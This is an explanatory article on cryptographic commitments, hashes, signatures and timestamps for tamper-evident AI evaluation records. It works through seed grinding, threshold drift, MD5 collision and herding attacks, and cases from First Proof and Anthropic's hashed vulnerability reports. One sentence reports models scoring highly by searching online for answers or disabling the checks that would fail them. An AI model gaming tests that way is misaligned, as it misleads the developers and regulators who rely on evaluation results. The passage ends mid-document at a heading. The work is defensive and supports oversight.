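# Commit-Reveal Schemes and External Timestamps for Records of AI Evaluation Results

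## What a record of an AI evaluation has to prove

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the replies. Developers, regulators and customers use the results to decide whether to release, approve or buy a model. The evaluator, who runs the test, usually also keeps the record and can change it after seeing the score.

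Some cryptographic tools make such changes detectable. In a commit-reveal scheme, an evaluator publishes a short value that fixes a hidden message, then reveals the message later. With an external timestamp, an outside service attests to when it received a fingerprint of the record. A public append-only log is a list of such fingerprints that anyone can monitor for deletions. All of these tools serve a verifier, meaning anyone who later checks the record without trusting the evaluator.

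### What the record contains

Take an evaluator who claims that a model passed a test at 0.85. The evaluator drew 200 questions from a pool of 10,000, and the model got 174 of them right. That is a score of 0.87 against a pass mark of 0.85, which 170 right answers would have met. A full record of this test has these parts:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Model version | the exact build that answered, and the company that served it |
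| Test questions | the 200 questions, and the pool of 10,000 |
| Prompts and settings | the wording around each question, the limit on reply length, the temperature (how much chance enters the model's choice of words) |
| Random seed | 42 |
| Pass mark | 0.85 |
| Raw outputs | the model's 200 replies, word for word |
| Score | 174 of 200, or 0.87 |

The seed is the number that software starts from when it draws questions "at random". The draw is a fixed calculation, so the same seed, pool and software give the same 200 questions every time. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports this. Its *inspect_ai.dataset* reference lists options to shuffle the questions, set a seed and limit the number of questions. A verifier who has the pool and the seed can redraw the questions and compare them, but this doesn't show why that seed was chosen.

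The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance on what to keep in its July 2026 document, *Best Practice*. The document tells outside evaluators to retain full logs of inputs and outputs, including those of any model used as a judge. They should also record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code, and all prompts and settings. *Best Practice* also recommends tagging each log so that a reader can tell a debugging run from a final one.

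The public usually sees less than this. For one set of evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, plans to display the dataset, task, model name, metric, scores and uncertainty for each result. That is enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't let anyone draw the questions again or reread the answers. Even the pass mark can be hard to find. One developer went through all 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their thresholds, and reported in a funding appeal on Manifund that a reader could recover the rule separating a good result from a bad one in three of them. The appeal is for a tool that records pass marks, so the count should be checked, though the document-by-document ledger behind it is public.

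### Why the evaluator is the party to guard against

Passwords and access controls are meant to stop outsiders from altering a record, but they don't stop the person who keeps the log. That person also chose the questions, ran the test and wrote the report. When the evaluator is the model's developer, a pass may decide whether a product ships.

Treating the evaluator as a possible cheat sets the standard of proof without accusing anyone. As the Manifund appeal points out, most of the time nobody cheated, but the evidence is missing either way. An honest evaluator whose pass mark was 0.85 from the start currently has no good way to show it.

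A second party's measurement would check the first, but one rarely exists. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test) had a score from only one party. That party is usually not the developer, since the share of pairings reported only by the developer was at most 15.1%, on benchmarks for AI agents, but outside evaluators also keep their own logs.

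Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, 94 of 181 groups of scores diverged by more than 5%. Different prompts and settings could well account for much of this, and the divergence is not evidence of cheating, but a reader usually can't tell what caused it. For 180 pairings that had both a developer's report and an outsider's, Reuel and colleagues found that developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to repeat the run, while outsiders had filled in 16.6% of them on average.

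### Why a date settles nothing

The date on a report doesn't prove when the report was written, because the evaluator typed it. A file's timestamp is also weak evidence, since it comes from the computer's own clock, which its owner can set, and a single command can give an existing file any date. Programmers' version histories have the same weakness because their dates come from the programmer's machine.

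The creation time in an evaluation log doesn't prove when the log was created. Inspect writes that time in a field of the log and at the start of the file name. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide warns that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The warning is for people who open other people's logs, because a log can name code to run, but it also applies to dates.

Evaluators need to edit logs in their ordinary work, so an edited log is not in itself a sign of misconduct. Inspect has a function for correcting scores after a run, which keeps the old value along with the editor's name and reason. The guide's example raises a score to 0.95 because of a bug in the grader. The Institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to grade a finished run again, either keeping the old results or replacing them with the new ones. The Institute's *inspect log* reference lists a command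 that excludes questions in a finished log from its metrics. A verifier therefore can't treat every change as fraud, but also can't rely on the edit history, because the evaluator can write to the file that contains it.

### Seven questions for a verifier

"Can I trust this record?" is too vague to answer until we split it into narrower questions that need different evidence. An evaluator can cheat on any one of these and still have sound evidence for the others.

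1. *Is the record unchanged?* Suppose the model really got 168 questions right, a score of 0.84. The evaluator opens the log afterwards and turns six wrong answers into right ones.

2. *Did it exist by a given date?* The developer says that the test came before the model's release on 1 March. In fact nobody ran it until customers complained in April, and the evaluator then put a February date on the report. What would expose this is not-after evidence, proof that a record existed no later than a given time.

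3. *Did the evaluator make it after a given date?* The evaluator says that it drew the seed on the morning of the test. It drew the seed a month earlier, and in between the developer trained the model on those 200 questions. Proof that the seed existed early is no help here. The verifier needs not-before evidence, proof that the evaluator made the record no earlier than a given time.

4. *In what order did the evaluator make its parts?* The evaluator runs the test, sees 0.87, and only then writes down a pass mark of 0.85. Every part of the record is genuine. The developer sk8ordie84, in *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, calls this "threshold drift"; the usual remedy is pre-registration, which means recording the criteria before anyone knows the results.

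5. *Who made it?* The developer runs the test in-house and issues the report in the name of an independent laboratory. A related trick concerns the model and not the author: *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes "model switching", in which a company passes an audit with one model and serves its customers another.

6. *Did the evaluator pick the values fairly?* Before the official run, the evaluator tries one seed after another in private until 42 turns up 200 questions that the model happens to find easy. Then it announces 42 and runs the test. Cryptographers' word for this is grinding. Nobody altered anything afterwards, and the seed really did come before the official result.

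7. *Is anything missing?* The evaluator runs the test five times with different settings and publishes the best run. A flawless record of that run contains no trace of the other four.

Satisfactory answers to all seven questions don't show that a score is correct or that the test is good. If the grader marked a wrong reply as right, the record will preserve the mistake. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes score highly by searching for the answers online or by disabling the checks that would fail them, and a log of such a run can be unaltered, dated and complete. The test may also measure something other than the skill the evaluator intended. Luck can also raise a score. A model that would get 84% of the whole pool right will score 0.87 or better on a random 200 questions about one time in seven.

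### Hash functions

Most of the methods use a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. The most common one in this field is SHA-256. Software prints its 256-bit digests as 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. The same bytes give the same digest on any machine, and anyone can do the calculation.

The documentation of falsify, an open-source tool that records a test's criteria before the test runs, has a worked example that happens to use the same pass mark as the one above. The tool takes a 316-byte file with the metric, the pass mark, the seed and a few other fields, and hashes it. Then someone lowers the pass mark and leaves the rest alone:

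| Pass mark in the file | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 9cb2a71b75355dd52d56ea79212a79442eec6ed512bc93c4bb25ff897c4b1005 |
| 0.80 | 77559d468d45161d5194fe37deb20649de808c9440d20ba0c616cd2a1e851af9 |

The two digests match in 4 of their 64 places, the average for two random strings. Even a small edit produces a digest that looks unrelated to the original, so nobody can work towards a particular digest by adjusting the file gradually.

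There are only 2^256 possible digests and no limit to the number of possible files, so different files with the same digest must exist. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. A blind search for any two files that share a digest would take around 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer, and no one has published such a pair for SHA-256. In practice, an evaluator can't prepare two records with the same digest, one with a pass mark of 0.85 and the other with 0.80. Nobody can work backwards from a digest to the file either, though anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches.

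A hash function works on bytes, so files containing 0.8 and 0.80 have different digests even though the numbers are equal. PRML, the file format behind falsify, deals with this by prescribing one exact way to write each record before hashing it. A digest is also useless without the file it belongs to. The sample record in sk8ordie84's post includes a digest for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but that digest is the one SHA-256 gives for an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but a reader who doesn't do the calculation could mistake it for the dataset's real digest.

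Most importantly, comparing digests exposes the edit from 0.85 to 0.80 only if the verifier has the original digest from a source the evaluator couldn't alter. An evaluator who controls both the file and its digest can edit the file and recompute the digest, which is known as re-sealing.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature connects a file to the holder of a key. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key for everyone else. To sign a record, the software hashes it and uses the digest and the private key to compute a number called the signature. The verifier's software then checks the signature against the record and the public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check. If someone changes the pass mark in a signed record, the digest changes and the old signature fails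 the check.

A digital signature protects a record against forgery by others, but not against changes by the signer. A developer can't issue a report under an independent laboratory's signature without the laboratory's private key. But an evaluator who edits its own record can sign the new version with the same key, and the new signature will be as valid as the old one. The signer also fills in the signing date, if there is one. And a public key is only a number, so somebody has to establish whose it is. The IETF's *Proof of Process* (2026), a draft specification about how people write documents and not an adopted standard, makes the general point that signatures prove possession of a key, timestamps prove existence, and neither reveals how a document evolved.

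Hashes and signatures are enough to build a usable evidence format. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) builds one from a single hash function and a single signature scheme, and proves under standard assumptions that tampering with a finished record is detectable. No such proof covers a false value that the evaluator entered before signing.

Evaluation software has been slow to adopt even this much. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents. Its reports are still unsigned, and the paper states that "any party in the chain could edit" them. Hashes and signatures are planned.

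## How a commitment seals a value and how it is opened

An evaluator sometimes has to fix a value early but keep it secret until later, as with the seed in the running example. If the evaluator announces 42 a month before the test, the developer can train the model on the 200 questions. But if the evaluator announces it only after the test, nobody can tell whether it was 42 all along. A commitment lets the evaluator publish something before the test that fixes the seed, and reveal the seed itself afterwards.

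### The formal definition

A commitment scheme has three steps:

- To commit, the evaluator takes a message m and a fresh random value r, calculates c = Commit(m; r), and publishes c.
- To open the commitment, the evaluator publishes m and r.
- To verify it, anyone recalculates Commit(m; r) and accepts if the result equals c.

The message can be of any size. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* it is an entire AI model.

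The scheme needs two properties. The first is binding, which means that nobody can feasibly find a commitment c and two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), that both pass the check with m different from m′. The evaluator chooses c, so binding must hold even against an evaluator who tries to construct a c that can be opened both ways.

Hiding is easiest to define as a game. An observer names two messages, say "pass" and "fail". The evaluator flips a coin to choose one, commits to it, and gives the observer the commitment c. The scheme is hiding if no feasible calculation lets the observer identify the chosen message noticeably more than half the time. Because the observer picks the two messages, the definition covers even values that are very easy to guess.

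The usual way to build a commitment is with a hash function H:

c = H(salt, message)

The salt is a long random string, and it plays the part of r.

### Sealing and opening the example

Suppose the evaluator wants to fix the pass mark and the seed before the test.

1. It writes the record as `{"pass_mark":0.85,"seed":42}`, which is 28 bytes long.
2. It draws a salt of 32 random bytes from the operating system's random number generator.
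3. It puts the salt in front of the record and hashes all 60 bytes with SHA-256. The result is c.
4. It publishes c somewhere it can't alter later, and stores the record and the salt. If it loses the salt, it can never open the commitment.
5. After the test, it publishes the record and the salt.
6. The verifier hashes the two together and compares the result with c.

To change the pass mark to 0.80 after seeing the score, the evaluator would need to find a different salt that gives the same c with the altered record, which would take around 2^256 attempts. It is also infeasible to find two records that give the same c before publishing anything. A successful check shows that the evaluator had settled on 0.85 and 42 when it published c, but not how it arrived at 42.

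A commitment is binding because two valid openings with different messages would be two different inputs with the same digest, and such pairs are hard to find. This only works if the salt has a fixed length. Suppose a tool accepts salts of any length and joins the salt and the seed as text, so that the hashed string ends in "7142". The evaluator can open it as a salt ending in 7 and the seed 142, or as a salt ending in 71 and the seed 42. The hashed text is identical in both cases, so the digest matches either way, even with a perfect hash function.

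Hiding the message requires a stronger assumption than collision resistance. A function could make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output and still reveal part of the message by copying the last bit of its input into its output. Cryptographers assume that SHA-256 behaves much like a random function, and nobody has found a leak of this kind in it.

### Why the salt matters

A score given to one decimal place between 0 and 100 has only 1,001 possible values. If the evaluator publishes the plain hash of "87.0", an observer with a laptop can hash every possible score in a few milliseconds and see which digest matches. Seeds are hardly safer, because many programs use 32-bit seeds. There are about 4.3 billion of these, and a graphics card can calculate billions of SHA-256 digests per second.

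With a 256-bit salt, the observer would have to try every score with every possible salt, which is infeasible. The salt also hides whether two commitments contain the same score, since equal messages with different salts give unrelated digests. The evaluator needs a fresh salt for each commitment. If it seals five scores with one salt and opens the first, it reveals the salt for the other four, and an observer can then recover each of those scores in at most 1,001 guesses.

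Tools for AI evaluation don't always include a salt. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* (2026) includes a sample record in PRML, the format behind falsify, and the record has no salt. This usually does no harm, because falsify publishes the whole record by default. But falsify can also publish only the hash and its timestamps, and then secrecy depends on whether some field in the record is hard to guess. The field most likely to be hard to guess is the claim ID, which the tool generates in a standard format with up to 74 random bits. It would serve as an accidental salt if nobody published it, although cryptographers usually ask for at least 128 bits. The ID in the sample record is almost all zeros, so it would not help hide the record.

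nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, a draft scheme for people who write benchmarks, takes the plain SHA-256 digest of each test file and publishes the list. Nobody will guess a long, original question word for word. But anyone who suspects that the benchmark reuses a particular public file can hash that file and check, and a file that contains only a short answer is as exposed as the score was.

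### Perfect hiding and perfect binding

The security of a hash commitment is "computational", meaning that it depends on limits to computing power. Some schemes instead have either perfect hiding or perfect binding, which would hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Pedersen commitments, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, are perfectly hiding. They use two public numbers, g and h, and arithmetic in which every result is the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The commitment to m is

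c = g^m × h^r

where r is random. A toy version with the prime 23, g = 2 and h = 3 can seal a score from 0 to 10. To seal a score of 4, the evaluator draws r = 2 and calculates 2^4 × 3^2 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6. So c = 6. But a score of 7 with r = 3 gives 2^7 × 3^3 = 3,456, which also leaves 6. In fact every score from 0 to 10 has exactly one r from 0 to 10 that produces 6, so the commitment carries no information about the score, however long an observer calculates.

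The same fact means that a second opening always exists, so binding depends on the evaluator being unable to find it. To find it, the evaluator would need the x for which g^x = h. This is easy in the toy version, where x is 8 because 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. For the very large numbers that real systems use, nobody knows a feasible method on today's computers. However, an evaluator who picked x first and computed h from it could open any commitment to any score. Someone else should therefore choose g and h, or the evaluator should derive them from a public phrase by a procedure that anyone can repeat.

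No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If hiding is perfect, a commitment to 87.0 is equally likely to have come from 84.0, so some r must open it as 84.0, and an evaluator with unlimited computing power could find that r. If binding is perfect, the commitment can't be opened as a different message, so an observer with unlimited computing power could find the committed message by trying every message with every r until one matched.

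For evaluation records, a salted hash is usually the better choice because it is simple, needs no g and h, and most of these values only need to stay secret until the opening. Pedersen commitments are useful when the evaluator wants to calculate with sealed values, because multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their messages. An evaluator who has sealed a mark of 0 or 1 for each of 200 answers can multiply all 200 commitments and open only the product, which shows a total of 174 without showing which answers were right. The verifier would also need a proof that every sealed mark is 0 or 1, since a single mark of 7 could otherwise make up for seven wrong answers.

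### The same record must give the same bytes

An honest evaluator can fail the check if its software and the verifier's software write the same record differently. *I implemented PRML in two languages* (2026) describes how PRML's author, who signs as Studio-11, ran into this when writing a JavaScript version of the format's original Python software. One test record had a pass mark of 1.0. Python wrote this as `1.0`, but JavaScript wrote `1` because it doesn't distinguish the two. The digests therefore differed, and a verifier with the JavaScript version would have concluded that someone had altered an honest record.

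The author later wrote versions in Go and Rust and found more differences. Go stores named fields in no particular order, so it produced different bytes until the author sorted them. Python wrote one millionth as `1.0e-06`, while Rust wrote `0.000001`.

Those mismatches hurt honest evaluators, but another bug in the JavaScript version could have let a dishonest evaluator change the seed after committing to it. PRML allows seeds up to 18446744073709551615. JavaScript's ordinary numbers are exact only up to about 9 quadrillion, so the JavaScript version turned this seed into 18446744073709552000. The neighbouring seed, 18446744073709551614, rounds to the same number. Software that rounds before hashing would therefore accept either seed for one commitment, even though the two would normally draw different questions. The rule for writing records must therefore always give the same bytes for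 the same record and never give the same bytes for two different records.

A rule of this kind is called a canonical encoding. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines one for JSON, a common text format for data. JCS removes spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes numbers the way JavaScript does, and stores the text in one standard character encoding. The number 4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. The record in the running example already has this form. Because JCS rounds long integers as JavaScript does, Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing them as text, and PRML's author proposed the same remedy for seeds. JCS also doesn't change how accented letters are stored, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as an "e" plus an accent look identical on screen but give different digests.

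The two sides must also agree on which rule to use, since PRML writes `1.0` where JCS writes `1`. The four language versions of falsify agree byte for byte on 21 shared test records. This is good evidence that the rule is workable, but all four versions come from the same project, and no one outside it has written another yet.

An evaluator can also avoid the problem by keeping the exact file it hashed and publishing that file at the opening. The verifier then hashes the file's bytes as they are. A canonical encoding is necessary only when software reads the record and writes it out again before the check.

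### When the hash function is weak

Binding fails if the evaluator can find a collision, meaning two records with the same digest. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors published collisions for MD5, an older hash function with 128-bit digests. Those first examples were pairs of meaningless strings, and many practitioners thought they posed little danger.

On 30 November 2007, almost a year before the US presidential election, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) published an MD5 digest in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* as a commitment to the name of the next president. They explained on the same page that they had prepared twelve PDF files with that digest, each naming a different winner. They made ten of the names public, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. After the election, they only had to publish the file naming the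 winner and withhold the others. *Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and Applications*, a later paper by the same researchers, reported that their prediction had been correct.

The method exploits the way MD5 processes a file one block at a time, carrying an internal state from each block to the next. Two files that name different candidates reach different states. Stevens and colleagues first searched for random-looking bits that gave the difference between the two states a particular form. They then added calculated blocks that removed the remaining difference step by step, until the states were equal. After that, identical endings kept them equal. A collision of this kind merges two states into one, so merging twelve files into one digest took eleven collisions. Each took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC.

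The extra bits were in an image that each PDF contained but did not display. According to the three researchers, inspecting one file, even bit by bit, would not reveal that the others existed. A digital signature does not solve this problem either, because the signer signs the digest, so one signature was valid for all twelve files.

An evaluator could do the same with scores. *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (2012) estimates that each collision takes about 2^39 basic MD5 operations. Preparing one report for each of the 1,001 possible scores would take 1,000 collisions, or around 550 trillion operations, a modest amount of work for a modern graphics card. The collision data would also be easy to hide in an evaluation record, since readers expect images, model files and overlong salts to look random.

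That trick requires a list of possible outcomes in advance. Kelsey and Kohno (2005), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, had already shown how to do without one. Their imaginary Nostradamus places a newspaper advertisement early in 2006 with the MD5 digest of his predictions, which supposedly include the closing price of every stock in the S&P 500 on the last business day of the year. Nobody could prepare a file for every combination of prices. It seems that he would need to work backwards from a digest to a file, which for MD5 would take around 2^128 attempts. He can in fact cheat for much less:

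1. He starts from a huge number of internal states, about 2^41 for MD5. He finds collisions that merge them in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on down to a single digest, which he publishes.
2. At the end of the year he writes down the true prices. He then tries one block of filler after another until the internal state matches any of his 2^41 starting points.
3. From there he follows the blocks that he calculated in advance, and they lead to the published digest.

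Kelsey and Kohno estimated that the attack would take about 2^87 operations for MD5. The filler is only 48 blocks long, around 3,000 bytes, and with some extra effort it can read like ordinary English. This filler is why Nostradamus's file went on to "many rambling and vague pronouncements". The attack still takes far more computation than the election trick, but it showed that if an attacker can find collisions for a hash function, its digests can't prove that anyone knew something in advance, even when there are far too many possible messages to list. A strict record format gives some protection, because a record of a few short fields has no room for 48 blocks of filler.

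The remedy is a stronger hash function. SHA-1, MD5's successor, is no longer strong enough, because *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions* (2019) extended to SHA-1 the kind of attack used in the election demonstration. This matters for evaluators who use Git, the most common software for version histories, because many Git repositories identify versions by SHA-1 digests. Cryptographers consider SHA-256, SHA-512 and the newer SHA-3 and BLAKE2 families safe. The herding attack on SHA-256 would take about 2^172 operations.

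A strong hash function doesn't help if the verifier compares only part of the digest. Some tools shorten digests on screen. For example, one program in falsify shows only 12 of the 64 characters in its status messages. An evaluator could find two records whose digests match in those 12 characters after about 17 million attempts, which takes seconds.

### Sealing a whole test and opening one question

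An evaluator may want to seal all 200 questions and later reveal only a few, keeping the rest secret for the next test. A single hash of the whole file doesn't allow this, because checking it requires the whole file. In nocherry's scheme, the evaluator instead publishes a list with one digest per question. The evaluator can then reveal questions individually, and the list also shows how many there are, but a list for 500 questions is 32,000 characters long.

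A Merkle tree reduces the published part to one digest. With four questions, the evaluator builds it as follows:

1. It hashes each question with its own salt, which gives the digests A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get the root, and publishes the root.

To open the third question while keeping the other three secret, the evaluator publishes the question, its salt, and the digests D and AB. The verifier hashes the question and salt to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the published root. An evaluator who had changed the question would need a hash collision at one of these steps to match the root.

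The proof grows slowly with the number of questions because each level of the tree halves the number of digests. Opening one of 200 questions takes at most 8 extra digests, or 256 bytes, and opening one from the full pool of 10,000 takes at most 14. Public logs use the same kind of tree to prove that entries have only been added, and none changed or removed.

Each question needs its own salt because opening one item can reveal a neighbouring item's digest. In the example, the evaluator had to publish D, the digest of the fourth item. If that item were only the letter of a multiple-choice answer and had no salt, anyone could find it in at most four guesses by hashing each possible letter and comparing the result with D.

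The evaluator should also mark the hashes of questions differently from the hashes of pairs, usually by putting a 0 in front of one kind and a 1 in front of the other. Without the marks, it could present the joined digests A and B as a question, and the check would succeed. Finally, the evaluator should publish the number of items and what each position holds, because the root shows neither. Otherwise, a tree could hold a pass mark of 0.85 in one position and 0.80 in another, and the evaluator could open whichever suited the result.

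## Sealed answers and sealed findings in two AI evaluations

In early 2026, two groups publicly sealed material as part of their AI evaluations. A team of mathematicians encrypted the answers to a test before anyone could attempt it. The AI developer Anthropic published hashes of unrepaired software flaws that its model had found.

### The First Proof answers

The First Proof project began with ten research-level mathematics questions, which Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues took from their own unpublished work (*First Proof*, 2026). Each question's contributor already had a proof of roughly five pages or less and had never put it on the internet, where a model might find it. The team published the questions in February 2026, posted the encrypted answers on the project's website, and invited everyone to try the questions for about a week. They withheld the decryption key until 11:59 pm Pacific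 time on 13 February.

The organisers encrypted their answers mainly to keep them secret, since participants could let their models search the web. The encrypted file could also serve as a commitment by the organisers. Someone who downloaded it in the first week and opened it with the released key would know that the organisers hadn't changed their answers after seeing other people's attempts. Downloading both the file and the key later would give less assurance, because the organisers ran the website and could have swapped the file.

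This mattered little for First Proof, because a mathematician can check whether a proof is correct regardless of when it was written. It would matter more for a test whose answer key depends on someone's judgement, because a late change to the key could turn a fail into a pass.

### When encryption works as a commitment

Encryption is designed to hide a message from people who don't have the key. The usual definition of a secure cipher covers only this protection, so the person who made the ciphertext (the encrypted text) may be able to produce a second key that decrypts it to a different message.

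This is easiest to see with the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message. In a toy version, the letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25. The organiser adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the sum is above 25. Encrypting YES with the key QBT gives OFL. If the organiser later prefers the opposite answer, it can announce that the key was BFN, which decrypts OFL to NAY. Some key decrypts OFL to any given three-letter word, so the ciphertext fixes only the length of the message.

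Ordinary ciphers such as AES have a short key, often 256 bits, for a message of any length. For a five-page proof, practically every other key turns the ciphertext into gibberish, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one that yields a different readable proof. Finding a key that yields a different readable message is much easier when the message is short. Many systems run AES in a mode that combines each byte of the message with a byte calculated from the key. A random key then has one chance in 256 of decrypting an encrypted "Y" as "N", so a cheat needs about 256 attempts. Decrypting a sealed score of "87.0" as "84.0" takes around 4.3 billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes.

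A cheat who plans ahead can get two openings from a long ciphertext as well. A widely used version of AES, AES-GCM, attaches a tag, which is a check value that lets the recipient detect tampering. An outsider can't forge the tag without the key, but the person who chooses the keys can do the following:

1. Pick two keys. Fill the first half of the ciphertext so that the first key opens it as one answer.
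2. Fill the second half so that the second key opens it as the other answer.
3. Calculate one extra block that makes the same tag valid under both keys.

Each key then gives a readable answer next to a stretch of gibberish, and software for some file formats skips over gibberish without complaint.

The remedy is to publish a digest of the key along with the ciphertext and the exact cipher settings. The digest needs no salt if the key is long and random. It fixes the key, and therefore the text, because decrypting the same ciphertext with the same key and settings always gives the same result. Unlike a plain hash commitment, this method puts the sealed text in public hands from the start, so the organiser can't lose it and only has to release the key. But the ciphertext reveals the message's approximate length.

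Abouzaid and colleagues don't name their cipher. With any ordinary cipher and proofs of this length, they would have had to prepare a second opening deliberately, and nothing suggests that they did.

### OpenAI's attempts

In this first round, participants ran the tests themselves, so OpenAI evaluated its own model. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company shared attempts at all ten problems at 12:00 am Pacific time on 14 February, one minute after the key's release.

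OpenAI mentions no hash from before that moment in its account, though somebody at the company may have posted one elsewhere. An earlier hash would prove that the file existed before the official answers became readable, if its date came from a clock OpenAI doesn't control. A verifier would also need the original file, because the preprint OpenAI published later has an extra appendix and would have a different digest even if every proof stayed the same.

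Copying from the released answers is unlikely even without a hash. A minute is very little time to decrypt ten answers and write up ten proofs. OpenAI also got problem 2 wrong after first believing that its attempt was probably correct, which would be very unlikely if it had seen the official answer. OpenAI estimates that at least five of its ten attempts have a high chance of being correct.

It is harder to establish how much of the work the model did. An earlier hash wouldn't help, because it could also have been made from a file that OpenAI's mathematicians had written by hand. OpenAI says it ran successive versions of a model that was still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later ones solved at least three more, again by the company's own estimate. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful. They asked it to expand or clarify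 some proofs after experts had commented, and had the model and ChatGPT go back and forth on verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI calls the human supervision "limited" and concedes that the process "was not as clean as we would like".

A verifier could learn more from a full log. Abouzaid and colleagues had asked participants to share, ideally, a complete transcript of their work with the AI system. OpenAI instead added an appendix of prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate" its staff's interactions with the models. Readers can't count the attempts or hints from this reconstruction.

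A hash also wouldn't show when OpenAI first had the questions. While choosing them, the organisers had tested about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off sharing their chats for training, but noted that OpenAI still keeps chats for 30 days and Google for three days. There's no sign that anyone at either company looked at them. Proving that nobody did would take evidence that the companies hadn't seen the questions before a certain date, but a hash can show only that the questions existed by a certain date.

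Organisers can at least date the submissions themselves instead of relying on entrants to do it. The Ramanujan Machine (2026), which runs another mathematics challenge, lists the SHA-256 hash of each submission on its website, with the submitter's name and the time to the second. A verifier then has to trust the organisers' timestamp instead of the entrant's.

### How the second round changed the procedure

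For the second round, the organisers took over the testing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems between 28 May and 1 June: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that call publicly available models. Each system received the ten problems in one file on a fresh cloud machine in First Proof's account. It had 24 hours to return its solutions, during which nobody could interact with it.

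| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | the participants | the organisers |
| Proof that the AI worked alone | none | "near-guaranteed", in the organisers' words |
| Choice among attempts | open to the participants | left to the system, which returned one solution per problem |
| Logs | transcripts if participants chose to share them | the organisers committed to publishing logs, outputs and code |
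| Grading | informal online discussion | two or three expert referees per solution |

The organisers gave the solutions random animal names so that referees wouldn't know which system had written each one. They also asked the people who wrote the problems to file a statement in advance about each proof's novelty, strategy and difficulty, a small form of pre-registration. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

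These changes resolve most of the doubts about OpenAI's first submission without cryptography, by giving First Proof control of the test. But a verifier must now trust First Proof, which ran the machines and collected the logs. Its editors could see which system each animal name referred to. The first round had no outside funding, but First Proof has since accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. A sceptic can examine the published logs and code, though the organisers chose what went into them.

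### Anthropic's fifteen hashes

Anthropic could not hand over its evidence in this way. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, over 99% of them still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without them readers had only the company's word. The report therefore includes hashes of some of the files, and Anthropic keeps the files themselves.

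The appendix lists fifteen hashes, eight of proofs of concept (programs or inputs that demonstrate a flaw) and seven of written reports. Each is a 56-character SHA-3-224 digest. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the affected party had had time to fix the flaw, and no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting it.

In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an unopened hash proves little. The files "could be empty", they write, but the hashes will later let Anthropic show that it had them at the time. Anyone can check that none of the fifteen hashes is the SHA-3-224 digest of an empty file, but a page of nonsense would have produced a hash that looked just as valid. Once a file is revealed, a verifier could run a proof of concept against the old version of the software to see whether it works. Even then, the file wouldn't show whether the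 model or one of Anthropic's security researchers had found the flaw.

The appendix gives a slightly wrong reason why the scheme is binding. It relies on preimage resistance, the difficulty of working backwards from a digest to a file, and argues that "for similar reasons" Anthropic can't reveal a different document later. But Anthropic wrote the documents, so binding depends on how hard it is to prepare two with the same digest in advance, as was done in the MD5 election demonstration. With SHA-3-224, finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, so the conclusion holds.

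The appendix also doesn't mention a salt. That is probably harmless, since the documents would be hard to guess. A software maintainer who received the identical file could recognise its hash in the list, but would already know about the flaw.

On 17 July, 101 days after publication, Carlini and colleagues' page still listed all fifteen only as hashes, so readers had no documents to check against them. Anthropic had broken its promise only if it had reported one of the flaws before 4 March. If it had reported all of them by the day of publication, the last deadline would have fallen on 20 August. But the page doesn't say when Anthropic reported the flaws, so if a hash stays sealed after August, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic reported the flaw late or missed its own deadline.

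### Who can prove the date

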